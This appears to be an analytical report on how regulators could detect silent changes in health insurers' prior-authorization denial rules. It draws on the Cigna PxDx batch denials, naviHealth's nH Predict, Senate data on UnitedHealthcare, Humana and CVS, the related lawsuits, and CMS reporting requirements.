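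These numbers apply to a single insurer or to a whole market. The 2022 study averaged only 16 denials per insurer, far too few to judge any one company. Testing each of 15 insurers separately would require about 6,600 files per period, so it would make sense to use denial rates and appeals to decide which insurers to examine first.

Independent re-review may be worthwhile even when the denial rate has hardly moved. Suppose an insurer issues 100 denials, 13 of them wrong. If it adds nine more wrong ones, the share of denials that are wrong rises from 13% to 20%, but total denials rise by only 9%, which a slight increase in requests could easily explain.

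### Cigna's batch denials

Review times are evidence of how a company reaches its decisions. In March 2023, ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported that doctors at the insurer Cigna had denied more than 300,000 payment requests over two months in 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. They used a process called PxDx, short for "procedure-to-diagnosis". Software compares each claim with a list of the diagnoses for which Cigna accepts a given test or treatment. Former employees said doctors then sign off on the mismatches in batches, and one described submitting 50 in ten seconds.

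The reporters took the average of 1.2 seconds from internal company documents. They also saw a spreadsheet showing how many PxDx cases each doctor had handled. Former Cigna doctors said these cases were all denials. The article does not explain how Cigna measured the time. At 1.2 seconds each, 300,000 denials would take 100 hours of doctors' time.

The spreadsheet supports the claim of very fast review even without the 1.2-second figure. One doctor denied 121,000 claims in January and February 2022. Those months had 41 weekdays, so a doctor who spent eight hours on these claims every weekday would have had less than ten seconds for each, which is too little time to read a patient's medical record.

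Cigna disputes the account. It told the reporters that the process speeds up payment for routine care and that it was "incorrect" to say doctors rejected claims without examining them. *California Judge gives Cigna a (partial) win in improper claim denial lawsuit* (Hilton, 2025) quotes a company statement that the review takes place after treatment, that most patients pay nothing extra, and that PxDx does not use AI or an algorithm. In the *Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)* (2025), Cigna called the 1.2-second figure inaccurate and said its doctors check the procedure, the diagnosis code, the coverage policy and other basic information. Doctors can make these checks without opening the patient's medical record.

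Patients sued Cigna in California in July 2023. On 31 March 2025, Judge Dale Drozd allowed some of them to pursue claims for breach of fiduciary duty and unfair competition but dismissed their claim for unpaid benefits. *Judge advances case over Cigna use of algorithms to deny health claims* (Courthouse News, 2025) reports that he rejected Cigna's argument that an algorithm may decide "so long as a medical director pushes the button". He considered only whether the patients' allegations were plausible, not whether they were true. In its formal answer that May, Cigna (2025) admitted using PxDx to determine whether some services were medically necessary.

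Drozd also dismissed three of the six plaintiffs because Cigna submitted evidence that their claims had not gone through PxDx. Patients evidently could not tell from a denial letter which process had produced it. A fourth plaintiff left the case in August 2026, according to the *Stipulation of Dismissal of Plaintiff Abdulhussein Abbas* (2026). By then Cigna had handed over nearly 2.1 million pages of documents. The *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026) proposed giving the two remaining plaintiffs until 29 October to ask the court to let them represent other patients. An earlier order set the trial for November 2027. A similar case is under way in Connecticut.

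### Fast review and changes in the rule

If doctors approve a batch of denials in seconds, the list determines the outcome and the doctors add almost nothing. The speed does not show that the denials are wrong, because a correct list can produce correct denials quickly. A former Cigna executive who helped create PxDx said it let the company cheaply identify claims it had a right to deny. Speed also does not show that the rule has changed, since Cigna could have applied the same list at the same speed for years.

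The rule can also change without any drop in review time. In 2014 Cigna was paying every claim for a certain nerve damage test without review, according to an internal presentation. It then added the test to the PxDx list, expecting the change to produce more than 17,800 denials a year and save about $2.4 million. Doctors went from spending no time on these claims to perhaps a second on each denial, so a regulator looking for faster reviews would have missed the change.

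Total denials would not have shown it clearly either, because 17,800 is 1% of the roughly 1.8 million denials a year that PxDx produced at its early 2022 pace. The denial rate for the nerve test alone, however, would have risen abruptly from zero.

A sudden fall in review time is more informative than a short review time. If a company's doctors stopped spending ten minutes on each denial and began signing them in batches, a change-point method could date the switch, and a regulator could compare decisions on similar cases before and after it. The full distribution of times would be more useful than the average, because a few long reviews can hide thousands of instant ones. But review times can also fall because cases get simpler, and a company that knows regulators are watching can inflate the times by leaving files open on a screen.

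Appeals would reveal little about how many PxDx denials were wrong. Cigna expected patients to appeal only 5% of these denials, so even if every appeal succeeded, the share of wrong denials could be anywhere from 5% to 100%. Cigna's appeal decisions may also be unreliable. One patient appealed the denial of a $350 vitamin D test that had found a deficiency. A second Cigna doctor upheld the denial because the patient had no previously documented deficiency. An outside reviewer reversed it seven months after the test.

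## Medicare Advantage denials: what the Senate and reporters established

Outsiders have both leaked documents and a series of denial rates for Medicare Advantage, whereas for Cigna's batch denials they had only the documents. In 2023 the health news outlet STAT published internal documents and employees' accounts from naviHealth, the UnitedHealth subsidiary that manages post-acute care. A Senate subcommittee then obtained yearly counts of requests and denials, along with many more documents. Based on the counts, UnitedHealthcare almost certainly became stricter between 2019 and 2022. The evidence about the cause is weaker, and much of it concerns a different decision from the one the Senate counted.

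### STAT's series on nH Predict

According to KFF Health News' *Attack of the Medicare Machines*, the reporting began in November 2022, when a source who ran nursing homes complained to the reporter Bob Herman about payment denials. The source blamed an algorithm that allowed patients only 17 days. Herman and his colleague Casey Ross published four articles between March and December 2023. Ross and Herman (2023) drew on court files, confidential company documents, internal messages and interviews with current and former employees, most of them anonymous.

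The algorithm, nH Predict, compares a patient's diagnosis, age, living situation and physical function with those of similar people in a database of 6 million patients. It then estimates how much therapy the patient will need and when the patient can leave. NaviHealth staff run it while the patient is in hospital and again on arrival at a skilled nursing facility. The company has published no study of the algorithm's accuracy.

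An insurer's two main decisions about post-acute care are whether to pay for admission and, later, when to stop paying. The first three STAT articles are mostly about when insurers stop paying. The Senate's denial rates cover only admissions, so an insurer could cut every stay short without changing its denial rate.

The best-documented case is Frances Walter, an 85-year-old with a shattered shoulder, whose insurer had hired naviHealth. In 2019 naviHealth's algorithm, nH Predict, predicted a stay of 16.6 days, and the insurer stopped paying on the 17th day. Two days before the denial, a naviHealth medical director had cited the prediction while arguing that Walter no longer met Medicare's criteria. A federal judge later called the decision "at best, speculative". This is strong evidence that the prediction influenced one coverage decision, but not that such predictions routinely did. The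 Senate report's example of nH Predict has the same month, prediction and day of denial, so it is probably Walter's case and not a second one.

naviHealth's performance targets are evidence of a wider practice. In 2022 case managers had to keep patients' stays within 3% of the days the algorithm projected, and in 2023 within 1%. The target applied to each manager's patients as a group. Under the 1% target, if the algorithm projected a combined 100 days for ten patients, they could stay 101 days in total. If one of them needed five extra days, the others had to leave a combined four days early.

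NaviHealth did not dispute the 1% figure. It said the target was one of several measures and was based on company-wide data, and that supervisors did not apply it to individual patients. Former case managers described the target as a strict requirement. One of them, Amber Lynch, said the company fired her for missing performance goals, including this one, and for late paperwork. The target's existence is therefore well established, but the evidence of its effect on patients comes from a few employees' accounts.

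Tightening such a target is a silent policy shift that requires no change to the software. It would be very hard to see in totals, because moving from 103 days to 101 shortens the average stay by only 2%. Even that may overstate the change. The 2023 target counted short stays, such as those of patients who soon returned to hospital, and the 2022 document does not mention them. If managers left short stays out in 2022, including them made the new target easier to meet.

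The number of fast-track appeals against the end of rehabilitation coverage is the closest thing to an outcome statistic for these decisions. Across all Medicare Advantage insurers, it rose from about 96,000 in 2020 to more than 227,000 in 2022. Growing enrolment explains some of the increase, and the totals do not separate out naviHealth's cases.

### Hidden rules for admission requests

The December 2023 article is the most relevant to the Senate's figures because it covers admissions. Internal documents listed types of skilled nursing request that naviHealth's nurses and therapists could not approve. These included most requests for people who lived permanently in nursing homes, for patients with wounds, and for patients whose cognitive impairment affected their therapy. Staff had to send these requests to the company's doctors, who alone could deny them. A current and a former employee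 said the doctors usually denied them.

NaviHealth rejected that description but said it did not know its denial rates for these cases. It said the cases were complex enough to need a doctor's review. That may be a good reason for the rule, but sending a case to a doctor also removes the chance of quick approval, as raising EviCore's threshold does.

On 8 November 2023, managers told staff to stop following the restrictions. NaviHealth attributed the change to an internal review, while Ross and Herman pointed out that federal audits were about to begin. Two employees also said the company had used nH Predict to screen admission requests until summer 2023. NaviHealth answered only that it did not use the tool to make coverage decisions.

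If these accounts are right, naviHealth eased its rules twice in 2023 without telling patients or their doctors. The article does not give the date the restrictions began, which an analyst would need to test whether they caused the earlier rise in denials.

Goldsmith Awards' *Denied by AI* credits the series with prompting new federal rules, but Medicare officials had already proposed limits on insurers' private coverage criteria the December before the series began, according to its first article. The series may still have added pressure.

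### What the subcommittee obtained

The U.S. Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations opened its inquiry on 17 May 2023. It asked UnitedHealthcare, Humana and CVS, which together covered nearly 60% of Medicare Advantage members, for their annual numbers of requests and denials from 2019 to 2022, broken down by type of post-acute facility. It also asked how the companies trained and assessed reviewers, used contractors, and used predictive software. By October 2024 the companies had handed over more than 280,000 pages, including minutes, emails, training slides and savings forecasts.

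The subcommittee's majority staff, who worked for its Democratic chairman, Richard Blumenthal, wrote the report. Humana called it "a partisan report laden with errors and misleading claims", according to Fierce Healthcare's *UnitedHealth, CVS and Humana increasingly deploy AI and deny post-acute care claims*. Partisanship could have affected which of the 280,000 pages the staff quoted and how they read them, but it is a weak objection to the denial rates, because the companies supplied those.

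The Senate evidence also depends partly on STAT's reporting, which the staff cited for the claim that managers pressed reviewers to follow the algorithm. The staff's own documents show that UnitedHealthcare was interested in automation and that naviHealth used nH Predict in planning care, but they don't show that the algorithm caused any of the denials in the table.

### UnitedHealthcare's documents and denial rates

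The table sets the main events beside UnitedHealthcare's initial denial rates. Optum, which bought naviHealth, is another part of UnitedHealth Group.

| Year | Skilled nursing | Inpatient rehabilitation | Long-term acute care | All three | Events |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 1.4% | 43.6% | 53.7% | 8.7% | |
| 2020 | 4.1% | 41.8% | 50.9% | 10.9% | May: Optum buys naviHealth |
| 2021 | 7.3% | 55.4% | 69.2% | 16.3% | March: a committee agenda announces the move of post-acute care to naviHealth. April: a committee hears that tests of an automation model produced more denials. May: it tentatively approves the model |
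| 2022 | 12.6% | 71.4% | 83.7% | 22.7% | First full year under naviHealth |

The automation model sorted requests into those the company could approve automatically and those staff had to review. It used a service's existing denial rate, its potential for fraud or waste, and the money that automatic approval would save. The minutes record "an increase in adverse determination rate" in early tests and attribute it to evidence against approval that the original reviewers had missed. Even if the extra denials corrected earlier mistakes, as the company's explanation implies, the change would still be a policy shift, because similar requests would have been denied more often than before.

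These minutes are good evidence that managers knew the model could increase denials and went ahead, but weak evidence that it caused the rise in the table. The Senate report does not give the size of the increase in the tests or the date the model went into use. It also does not establish that the model ever handled post-acute requests, which were moving to naviHealth at the time. The April meeting also approved a second tool, which pointed reviewers to relevant evidence and cut six to ten minutes from each review. The report describes no effect of this tool on denials.

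The move to naviHealth fits the figures better, particularly for rehabilitation and long-term acute care, where denial rates fell slightly in 2020 and rose by 14 to 18 points in 2021. If the rates jumped from their 2020 level to their 2022 level on a single day, and requests arrived evenly through the year, the 2021 averages imply a date in mid-July for rehabilitation, early June for long-term acute care, and mid-August for skilled nursing. All three dates fall after the announcement in March, as they should if the move caused the rise.

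But yearly data cannot show whether the rates jumped or rose gradually. A steady rise between 2020 and 2022 would have put the 2021 rates at about 8.4%, 56.6% and 67.3%, all within two points of the actual figures. Monthly rates and the date of the handover would settle this, and UnitedHealthcare presumably has both.

Skilled nursing fits less well, although the Senate staff made it their main example of naviHealth's effect. The denial rate had already almost tripled in 2020, before the move. Denials rose by about 5,100 that year while requests fell by 17,000, which suggests that the company had begun to tighten its rule or that the pandemic had greatly changed the patients. The rate rose by more percentage points in each later year, but by a smaller proportion. About a quarter of the 11.2-point rise from 2019 to 2022 therefore needs another explanation, which the report's documents do not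 provide.

Even if the move caused most of the rise, it is still unknown which part of naviHealth's operation was responsible. The company brought its own software, reviewers, forms and internal restrictions. The Senate staff acknowledged that their data could reflect either software or human discretion. Case-mix adjustment and the fall in approvals make a stricter rule by far the best explanation for the figures, but neither can show who or what applied it.

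### How UnitedHealthcare replied

UnitedHealthcare told the Senate subcommittee that nH Predict did not decide admissions, but the notes on its January 2022 presentation describe the coordinator issuing an authorization after running the algorithm. Nobody could establish who had written the notes, and the company wrote that they were wrong if they implied that the algorithm decided admissions.

This denial is compatible with most of the evidence, because all three insurers said that only people could make the final decision to deny a request on medical grounds. But it does not address whether the algorithm influenced which requests reached a doctor or what the doctor saw. The two employees' account of screening concerns that influence, and the published documents do not settle whether it occurred.

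A spokesperson also told Fierce Healthcare that the report ignored Medicare criteria "demanding greater scrutiny around post-acute care". Strict criteria could explain why an insurer denies more requests for rehabilitation than for most other care. But the criteria had not changed substantially since at least 2019, except when they were relaxed during the pandemic, so they cannot explain why its denials rose.

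The company said that patients may choose to recover at home because Medicare limits nursing facility stays to 100 days and charges patients a share of the cost after 20. This explanation for the growth in home care has the same weakness, because those limits date from 1983. The company's new authorization requirement for some home services is a more convincing explanation, because it would increase requests even if patients' choices stayed the same. The data do not show how many people who received home care had first been refused a place in a facility.

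Internal emails from the following winter show that the company was worried about appeals. A working group discussed using machine learning to "flag" requests similar to ones that patients had appealed. The director describing the group's aims wrote of making the correct decision early and collecting enough clinical information at the start. Those steps would help patients, but the Senate staff feared that the company would correct only the denials patients were likely to contest. Either approach could reduce appeals, so a fall in appeals would not show which one the company had taken.

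### CVS: more requests and shorter stays

CVS's denial rates changed little, but its documents show a financial motive. In October 2022 the company estimated that 225,000 denials of inpatient admissions, across all its types of insurance, had saved $2.5 billion. Automating approvals would save at most $13.3 million in staff costs. Earlier that year it had set aside a plan to require fewer authorizations because the lost savings were "too large to move forward".

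A 2019 test by CVS shows how money can determine the threshold for automatic approval. CVS trained a model on past requests to predict which ones its staff would approve, then tried two settings on later requests. The maximum-savings setting automatically approved requests only where the staff time saved was worth more than the expected cost of mistaken approvals. The other setting kept approving requests until the savings and the expected cost were equal.

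| Result for Medicare Advantage requests | Maximum savings | Maximum automatic approvals |
|---|---|---|
| Approvals that staff thought should have been denials | 1.5% | 2.1% |
| Net result for CVS | gain of about $3.6 million | loss of more than $400,000 |

At the first setting, the mistake rate was 0.5% for ordinary hospital admissions and 5.2% for post-acute care. A presentation the next month suggested automatic approval for 12.2% of Medicare Advantage requests overall but only 2.0% of post-acute requests. The test counted mistaken approvals against the model but did not count patients wrongly refused care. CVS first used the model for admissions in May 2023, and only for skilled nursing, so the model cannot explain any of the 2019–2022 figures.

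Because requests for post-acute care had grown faster than CVS's enrolment, the Senate subcommittee's staff concluded that the company had subjected a growing share of this care to review. But according to a footnote in the same report, CVS had consistently required approval for all inpatient stays, including post-acute ones. If so, it could not have extended the requirement to more stays, and the extra requests must have come from hospitals asking more often. Nearly all of the extra requests were for skilled nursing, where requests grew by 62%. The pandemic waiver of the three-day hospital stay requirement may have contributed.

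A clearer change at CVS affected patients who had already been admitted. In April 2021 the company adopted Post-Acute Analytics, an outside firm's system that used AI to monitor patients in skilled nursing facilities. The programme began in Ohio and Kentucky, had approval for 16 states by late 2022, and ended in 2023. CVS first expected it to save $10 million to $15 million over three years, but within months raised the forecast to $77.3 million. Savings from shorter stays would not appear in a denial rate for admissions, so CVS's stable rates are not evidence that its treatment of patients stayed the same.

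CVS told Fierce Healthcare that many of the documents were outdated, drafts or internal deliberations that did not reflect final decisions. That is a fair objection to treating the 2019 test as company policy. CVS also cited a perfect score on a federal audit, but that audit covered compliance with rules for 2024 and is weak evidence about earlier years.

### Humana: training before a rise in denials

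Humana's denial rate for requests for long-term acute care hospitals rose from 49.5% in 2021 to 61.4% in 2022, and the suspected cause is training for human reviewers. In November and December 2021, a senior medical director led two sessions on these requests, attended by 128 and 125 reviewers. Each session included an anonymised case in which the correct answer was to deny. The slides for the second stressed that these hospitals are "a high cost intervention".

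The timing is more informative than at UnitedHealthcare because the sessions took place just before a new year in the data began. The sessions could also plausibly have changed how reviewers decided. At a similar session in June 2020, seven reviewers split four to three over whether to deny the same request. Training that moves all reviewers to one answer in such borderline cases changes the decision rule without changing the written criteria, and the criteria in the 2021 slides were the ones in common use.

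The size of the effect is much less certain. The Senate staff emphasised that the denial rate had grown by 54% since 2020, but 2020 was a pandemic low, and almost half of that rise came before the sessions. The 2022 rate was only 4.1 points higher than the 2019 rate. Humana had also suspended prior authorization at times in some places until early 2022, and resuming it could explain part of the increase.

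Humana had better evidence than these rates, because reviewers voted on each case before and after the training presentation. This was in effect sending the same request through the system twice, so the change in votes would directly measure how far the training moved decisions on that case. The Senate report gives how many people voted but not the results.

Humana told Fierce Healthcare that the staff had refused to correct errors it identified in redacted excerpts before publication, and that a federal audit of its prior authorization decisions had made no findings on post-acute care. In the quoted statement, Humana does not identify the errors.

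### The senators' letter of July 2026

On 14 July 2026 Blumenthal and Josh Hawley, a Republican who also sits on the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations, wrote to all three insurers about the inspector general's figures for June 2024. In the letter to UnitedHealthcare, they said that prior authorization's disproportionate effect on post-acute care had, "if anything, intensified". The claim is well supported for Humana but not for UnitedHealthcare.

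The table compares denial rates for 2022 and June 2024. The last row is a new calculation that applies both sets of rates to each company's 2022 mix of requests.

| Facility type | UnitedHealthcare, 2022 | UnitedHealthcare, June 2024 | Humana, 2022 | Humana, June 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skilled nursing | 12.6% | 12.9% | 6.3% | 13.5% |
| Inpatient rehabilitation | 71.4% | 66% | 51.3% | 54% |
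| Long-term acute care | 83.7% | 71% | 61.4% | 72% |
| All three, 2022 mix | 22.8% | 21.9% | 24.6% | 30.7% |

For UnitedHealthcare, the senators cited the 0.3-point rise in the skilled nursing denial rate and did not mention that the other two rates had fallen. If the company received as many requests in June 2024 as in an average month of 2022, random variation would typically move the monthly rate by about 0.2 points, so the rise may be due to chance. The senators also wrote that the increase would amount to thousands of additional denials a year. At the 2022 volume it would be about 800, and even 2,000 would require more than twice as many requests.

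A fall measured in a single month does not prove that the rule became more lenient either. The denial rate fell for every type of facility except skilled nursing, which is where the restrictions that naviHealth lifted in November 2023 had applied. Either those restrictions had affected few patients, or doctors and other staff continued to deny the same requests without them.

Humana's denial rate for skilled nursing more than doubled to 13.5%, which is also far above the 7.1% it recorded before the pandemic. The rise is too large to be chance. At Humana's 2022 volume it would mean about 4,700 extra denials a year, so the senators' "thousands" is right in this case. Their letter, as published in the Office of Senator Richard Blumenthal's *Blumenthal & Hawley Press Medicare Advantage Insurers About Refusal of Care*, appears to mislabel another figure. It gives 72% as Humana's denial rate for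 rehabilitation, but in HHS OIG's figures that is its rate for long-term acute care.

CVS's denial rates for long-term acute care and rehabilitation also rose. The evidence therefore suggests that denial rates worsened at two of the three companies, with the largest rise at one that had received less attention than UnitedHealthcare.

The letter also accuses UnitedHealthcare "and others" of denying claims "at record rates". Medicare Advantage insurers denied 7.7% of requests across all services in 2024, compared with 7.4% in 2022, according to KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026). "Record" is wrong for UnitedHealthcare's rehabilitation and long-term acute care requests, because the denial rates for both had been higher two years earlier.

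The senators asked the companies to provide, by 28 July, yearly counts from 2023 onwards. They also asked about decisions to end skilled nursing stays, including how long patients had stayed, how many appealed, and how many received another notice after winning an appeal. Those figures, unlike the admission data, would allow a test of STAT's main allegations.

### The lawsuit over nH Predict

Patients' families make similar allegations in *Estate of Lokken v. UnitedHealth Group*, a proposed class action filed in Minnesota in November 2023. According to *AI-Generated Denials* (2026), they allege that the company used AI in place of medical professionals and overrode doctors' judgement of what care was necessary. Optum says that the suit has no merit and that nH Predict is a guide for families and care providers and does not make coverage determinations (Becker's, *Judge denies UnitedHealth's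 bid to limit discovery in AI coverage denial case*).

In February 2025 the court allowed some of the claims to proceed, according to Law360's *Estate of Gene B. Lokken, The et al v. UnitedHealth Group, Inc*. It later rejected UnitedHealth's request to divide the exchange of evidence into stages. On 9 March 2026 a magistrate judge ordered the company to hand over a wide range of documents on its use of AI in claims, according to ArentFox Schiff's *Federal Court Orders Broad Discovery Against UHC in AI Coverage Denial Lawsuit*. The documents include internal records on whether the company designed the technology to override doctors' clinical judgement, Law360 reports.

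The public record lacks that evidence, but the order concerns disclosure to the plaintiffs and does not decide whether their allegations are true. In May, the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota gave the plaintiffs until 14 September to submit expert evidence in support of a class action (*Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order*, 2026).

In its *Defendants Motion to Amend* (2026), UnitedHealth asked for permission to add the filed-rate defence to its formal answer to the suit. This defence broadly prevents courts from awarding damages that would second-guess a price filed with a regulator. In the *Plaintiffs' Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants' Motion for Leave* (2026), filed on 17 August, the families replied that the deadline had passed more than a year earlier. UnitedHealth said it had delayed because it had not understood how the families intended to calculate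 damages.

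## What must be reported for a shift to be visible

The Senate subcommittee discovered the change at UnitedHealthcare because it could demand counts by facility type, which no regulator collected. The company's overall denial rate had barely moved. Whether official statistics show a silent policy shift therefore depends heavily on the design of a reporting form written years earlier.

### Choices in the reporting form

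Reporting denial rates by service category probably matters most, because an overall rate can hide much higher rates for post-acute care, as KFF points out. Insurers also have to use the same categories, or nobody can compare their rates.

The time unit determines how soon a change can show and how precisely an analyst can date it. If each record has its own date, the analyst can group the records by week, month or quarter.

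The regulator needs both initial and final denials, with a case number that links them, because an insurer can become stricter at either stage.

Partial approvals are harder to classify. If a doctor asks for 20 home visits and the insurer allows 8, the insurer could report an approval. Home health providers say insurers often authorise fewer visits than patients need, according to the Post-Acute Care Medicare Advantage Coalition's *Statement on OIG Reports Confirming Barriers to Post-Acute Care in Medicare Advantage*. Partial approvals can be measured only if insurers report both the amount of care requested and the amount approved.

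Withdrawn requests can conceal refusals too. A hospital may withdraw a request after the insurer's staff warn by telephone that it will be denied. If the form leaves out withdrawn requests, an insurer can enforce a stricter rule this way without raising its reported denial rate.

Reports need to name contractors because one contractor can change decisions at several insurers at once. In June 2024, naviHealth denied 14% of skilled nursing requests, insurers that reviewed requests themselves denied 11%, and other contractors denied 9%, according to HHS OIG. Reports that showed only whether a contractor took part would combine the 14% and the 9% into a rate of roughly 12% or 13%, close to the insurers' own 11%.

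Privacy rules can also hide a shift, because the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS) generally does not publish patient counts between 1 and 10. Suppose a small plan receives 40 rehabilitation requests a year and its denials rise from 2 to 10. Its denial rate has gone from 5% to 25%, but the public table is blank for both years. Combining several quarters or several small plans would make the count large enough to publish, but would make it harder to tell when the shift happened or which plan changed. The regulator can still use the full figures.

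### How a total can stay flat

Suppose an insurer denies 100 of 1,000 requests, then adopts a stricter rule and refuses 50 more of the same requests. Its denial rate should rise from 10% to 15%, but several reporting practices would keep it at or near 10%.

| Situation | Denials counted | Requests counted | Reported rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old rule | 100 | 1,000 | 10% |
| Stricter rule, full count | 150 | 1,000 | 15% |
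| The insurer also starts reviewing 500 routine requests and approves them all | 150 | 1,500 | 10% |
| It offers 50 patients a little of the care and reports partial approvals as approvals | 100 | 1,000 | 10% |
| It persuades doctors to withdraw 50 requests | 100 | 950 | 10.5% |
| It reverses 50 denials on appeal and reports only final denials | 100 | 1,000 | 10% |
| It stops reviewing 50 cases in advance and refuses payment after the care | 100 | 950 | 10.5% |

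The number of routine requests needed to hide a rise is easy to calculate:

added approvals = extra denials / old denial rate

At UnitedHealthcare's 2019 denial rate of 7.3%, about 14 added approvals offset one extra denial. The company's initial denials for post-acute care rose by about 52,300 between 2019 and 2022. To keep the rate at 7.3%, its total requests would have had to grow by about 716,000 with no other increase in denials.

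Some of that growth came from home health requests, which rose fourfold in 2022. UnitedHealthcare's denial rate for these requests fell between 2019 and 2022, which would also have held down the overall rate. The size of the effect is unknown because the U.S. Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations did not publish the counts.

The company told the subcommittee that the growth came from business strategies unrelated to nursing-facility denials. It said it had required authorization for more home services and had expanded in home health after CMS shortened the standard payment period from 60 days to 30. The new payment period began in January 2020, so it does not readily explain a jump two years later. The new authorization requirement fits the timing better. A company presentation from January 2022 describes a naviHealth programme for managing home health care that had started in Georgia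 and would expand to other markets that year.

If that explanation is right, reviewing more care lowered the company's overall denial rate, whether or not the company intended this. The programme's stated purpose was to save money by reducing the number of visits per patient. If the company approved the care but allowed fewer visits, a denial rate would not reflect those savings.

The opposite error is also possible, because a denial rate can rise while the rule stays the same. Some insurers exempt doctors whose requests they almost always approve, a practice called gold carding. If the insurer in the example exempts doctors who send 400 requests, all of which it would have approved, its denial rate rises from 10% to 16.7% (100 of 600). Regulators can also cause such a rise. After collecting data by service category, Massachusetts banned prior authorization for a range of services, including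 some that insurers had usually approved. Denial rates there may now rise because those approvals are no longer counted.

The number of denials per 1,000 members would be less vulnerable to these changes. Adding routine requests or exempting reliable doctors does not alter it, although relabelling still does.

### What US insurers must report

As of late 2026, Medicare Advantage insurers report to CMS each year how many requests they received and how many they approved in full, approved in part or denied. They do not have to break these numbers down by service. Researchers can obtain the figures for 2019 to 2024.

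A federal rule, CMS-0057-F, added public reporting by requiring insurers to post their 2025 figures on their websites by 31 March 2026. The public therefore had to wait almost 15 months to see the effect of a change made in January 2025. The rule also covers Medicaid, the public programme for people on low incomes, and plans on the federal insurance marketplace set up under the Affordable Care Act (ACA).

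Under this rule, an insurer must publish:

- the percentages of standard and urgent requests that it approved and denied
- the percentage of appealed standard denials that it reversed
- the percentage of requests that it approved after extending the review period
- the mean and median response times
- a list of the services that need prior authorization

Each percentage covers all services except drugs. Medicare Advantage insurers report separately for each contract with the government, and a contract can include several plans. Reporting the number of requests is optional. The rule doesn't specify the denominators, but CMS's template, *Prior Authorization Metrics Reporting*, updated in July 2026, now lists the ones CMS expects.

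KFF's *Prior Authorization Metrics Provide New Insights into Insurer Practices, but Gaps Remain* (2026) collected the first figures from the largest insurers in each market.

| Market | Standard requests denied | Urgent requests denied | Appealed standard denials reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicare Advantage | 12% | 10% | 67% |
| Medicaid managed care | 14% | 12% | 47% |
| ACA marketplace | 18% | 16% | 43% |

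The 12% average for Medicare Advantage is not comparable to the 7.7% that KFF calculated for 2024, so the difference is not evidence of a sharp rise. The 12% average covers six large insurers and weights each contract by its number of members, because many insurers did not publish their number of requests. In earlier data, KFF found that insurers with fewer requests per member tended to deny a larger share of them.

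The choice of weights can change the average denial rate considerably. For example, two insurers might have a million members each, with one denying 5% of 2 million requests and the other denying 20% of 500,000. The average denial rate is 12.5% when weighted by members and 8% when weighted by requests. Both insurers issue 100,000 denials, so the number of denials per member is the same.

UnitedHealth's figure is harder to explain. It denied 17% of standard requests in 2025, compared with 7.6% of all requests in 2022. Ending reviews of care it always approved could explain the whole rise only if that care had made up about 55% of requests. A stricter rule, the exclusion of urgent requests and the weighting by members could all have contributed. With the number of requests and denials for each service, an analyst could begin to separate these causes.

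Some of the first reports were impossible to find, and an insurer could report reversing 0% of denials on appeal without saying whether it had received any appeals. The July 2026 template clarifies that figures behind a login do not count as public, and it strongly recommends that insurers publish counts.

In April 2026, CMS proposed making the counts compulsory (CMS, 2026). The proposal would also require insurers to report how many denials they upheld on appeal and how many requests they denied after an extension. KFF says it would standardise the denominators but not require a breakdown by service. The proposal had not been finalised as of August.

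The list of services that need authorization may be more useful than the percentages. An outsider who saved each year's list could see which services an insurer had added or dropped, and would at least know when two years' denial rates cover different kinds of care.

### The service-level collection

CMS has designed a much more detailed collection, with one record for each decision. It proposed the collection in August 2024, and the White House budget office approved it in September 2025. That December, CMS announced a voluntary pilot for 2026, with the first data due late that year. CMS expects to include all plans in 2027, according to *Service Level Data Collection for Initial Determinations and Appeals* (Mulcahy, 2025).

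The draft would solve many of the problems above. It distinguishes full approvals, partial approvals, denials and dismissals, and it records withdrawn requests as a type of dismissal. Each record includes diagnosis codes, the main reason for a denial, and whether the insurer used its own coverage criteria. Each appeal has the same case number as the original decision. A separate table covers refusals to pay after care has been given, so a regulator could check whether denials had shifted to that stage.

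The identifiers would allow comparisons that the Senate's figures did not, such as how several insurers treated requests from the same hospital. CMS could use the patient's Medicare number to follow someone who was refused rehabilitation and later received home care.

Insurers would submit data about eight weeks after each quarter ends, so CMS would have the records of a January change by late May.

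The draft also has important gaps. Its contractor field accepts only yes or no, so a regulator could not identify naviHealth's decisions. The draft records the procedure requested but has no field for the number of visits or days. If an admission to a facility has no procedure code, the insurer types in a description. The records for requests made before care have no standard field for facility type, even though a breakdown by facility type revealed UnitedHealthcare's change.

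Review times would be incomplete because the decision field includes the time to the second, but the required format for a request's arrival includes only the date. Dozens of denials within a few seconds might suggest batch processing like Cigna's, but they could also reflect a batch of letters, since the recorded time is when the insurer finished notifying people.

In June 2026, HHS OIG recommended that CMS regularly collect request-level data, including a standardised service type and information about contractors. CMS neither agreed nor disagreed, and the recommendation remains open, with an update due on 7 December 2026. In their July letter, the two members of the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations asked UnitedHealthcare to support a standard field for facility type.

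Providers doubt that the full collection will happen. In *CMS Shifts MA Data Collection Initiative to a Voluntary Pilot*, LeadingAge questions whether the pilot further weakens oversight of the insurers. KFF does not expect the data to be available for several years. Even then, there will be no baseline from before the collection began, and the insurers that volunteer for the pilot may not be typical.

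### Burden, volume and privacy

Insurers and other commenters objected that the collection duplicated existing reports, that the files would be very large, and that companies needed more time to adapt their systems. CMS accepted that insurers would need time but replied that it had no data on which services required authorization or on denials of specific services. It expects to reduce other reporting once the new data are complete.

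Most of the reporting burden comes from building the system. CMS's *Service Level Data Collection for Initial Determinations and Appeals* estimates less than 30 minutes per response. That must cover a whole submission, since half an hour for each of the roughly 53 million decisions in 2024 would take more than 26 million hours. The 2024 rule also requires insurers to build electronic systems for receiving prior authorization requests (CMS, 2026), so much of the information should already be in a standard form.

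CMS had earlier argued that figures broken down by service could overwhelm the public. That is a reason to publish a simple summary, but a weak reason for a regulator not to collect the details, since a computer can handle 53 million records a year.

Privacy is a stronger objection to publication. A record with a diagnosis, a hospital and a date could identify a patient even without a name. CMS could keep the records confidential and publish tables by service, contractor and quarter, or give researchers supervised access. It has promised only to consider ways to publish the data while protecting privacy.

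### When should a rise trigger an audit?

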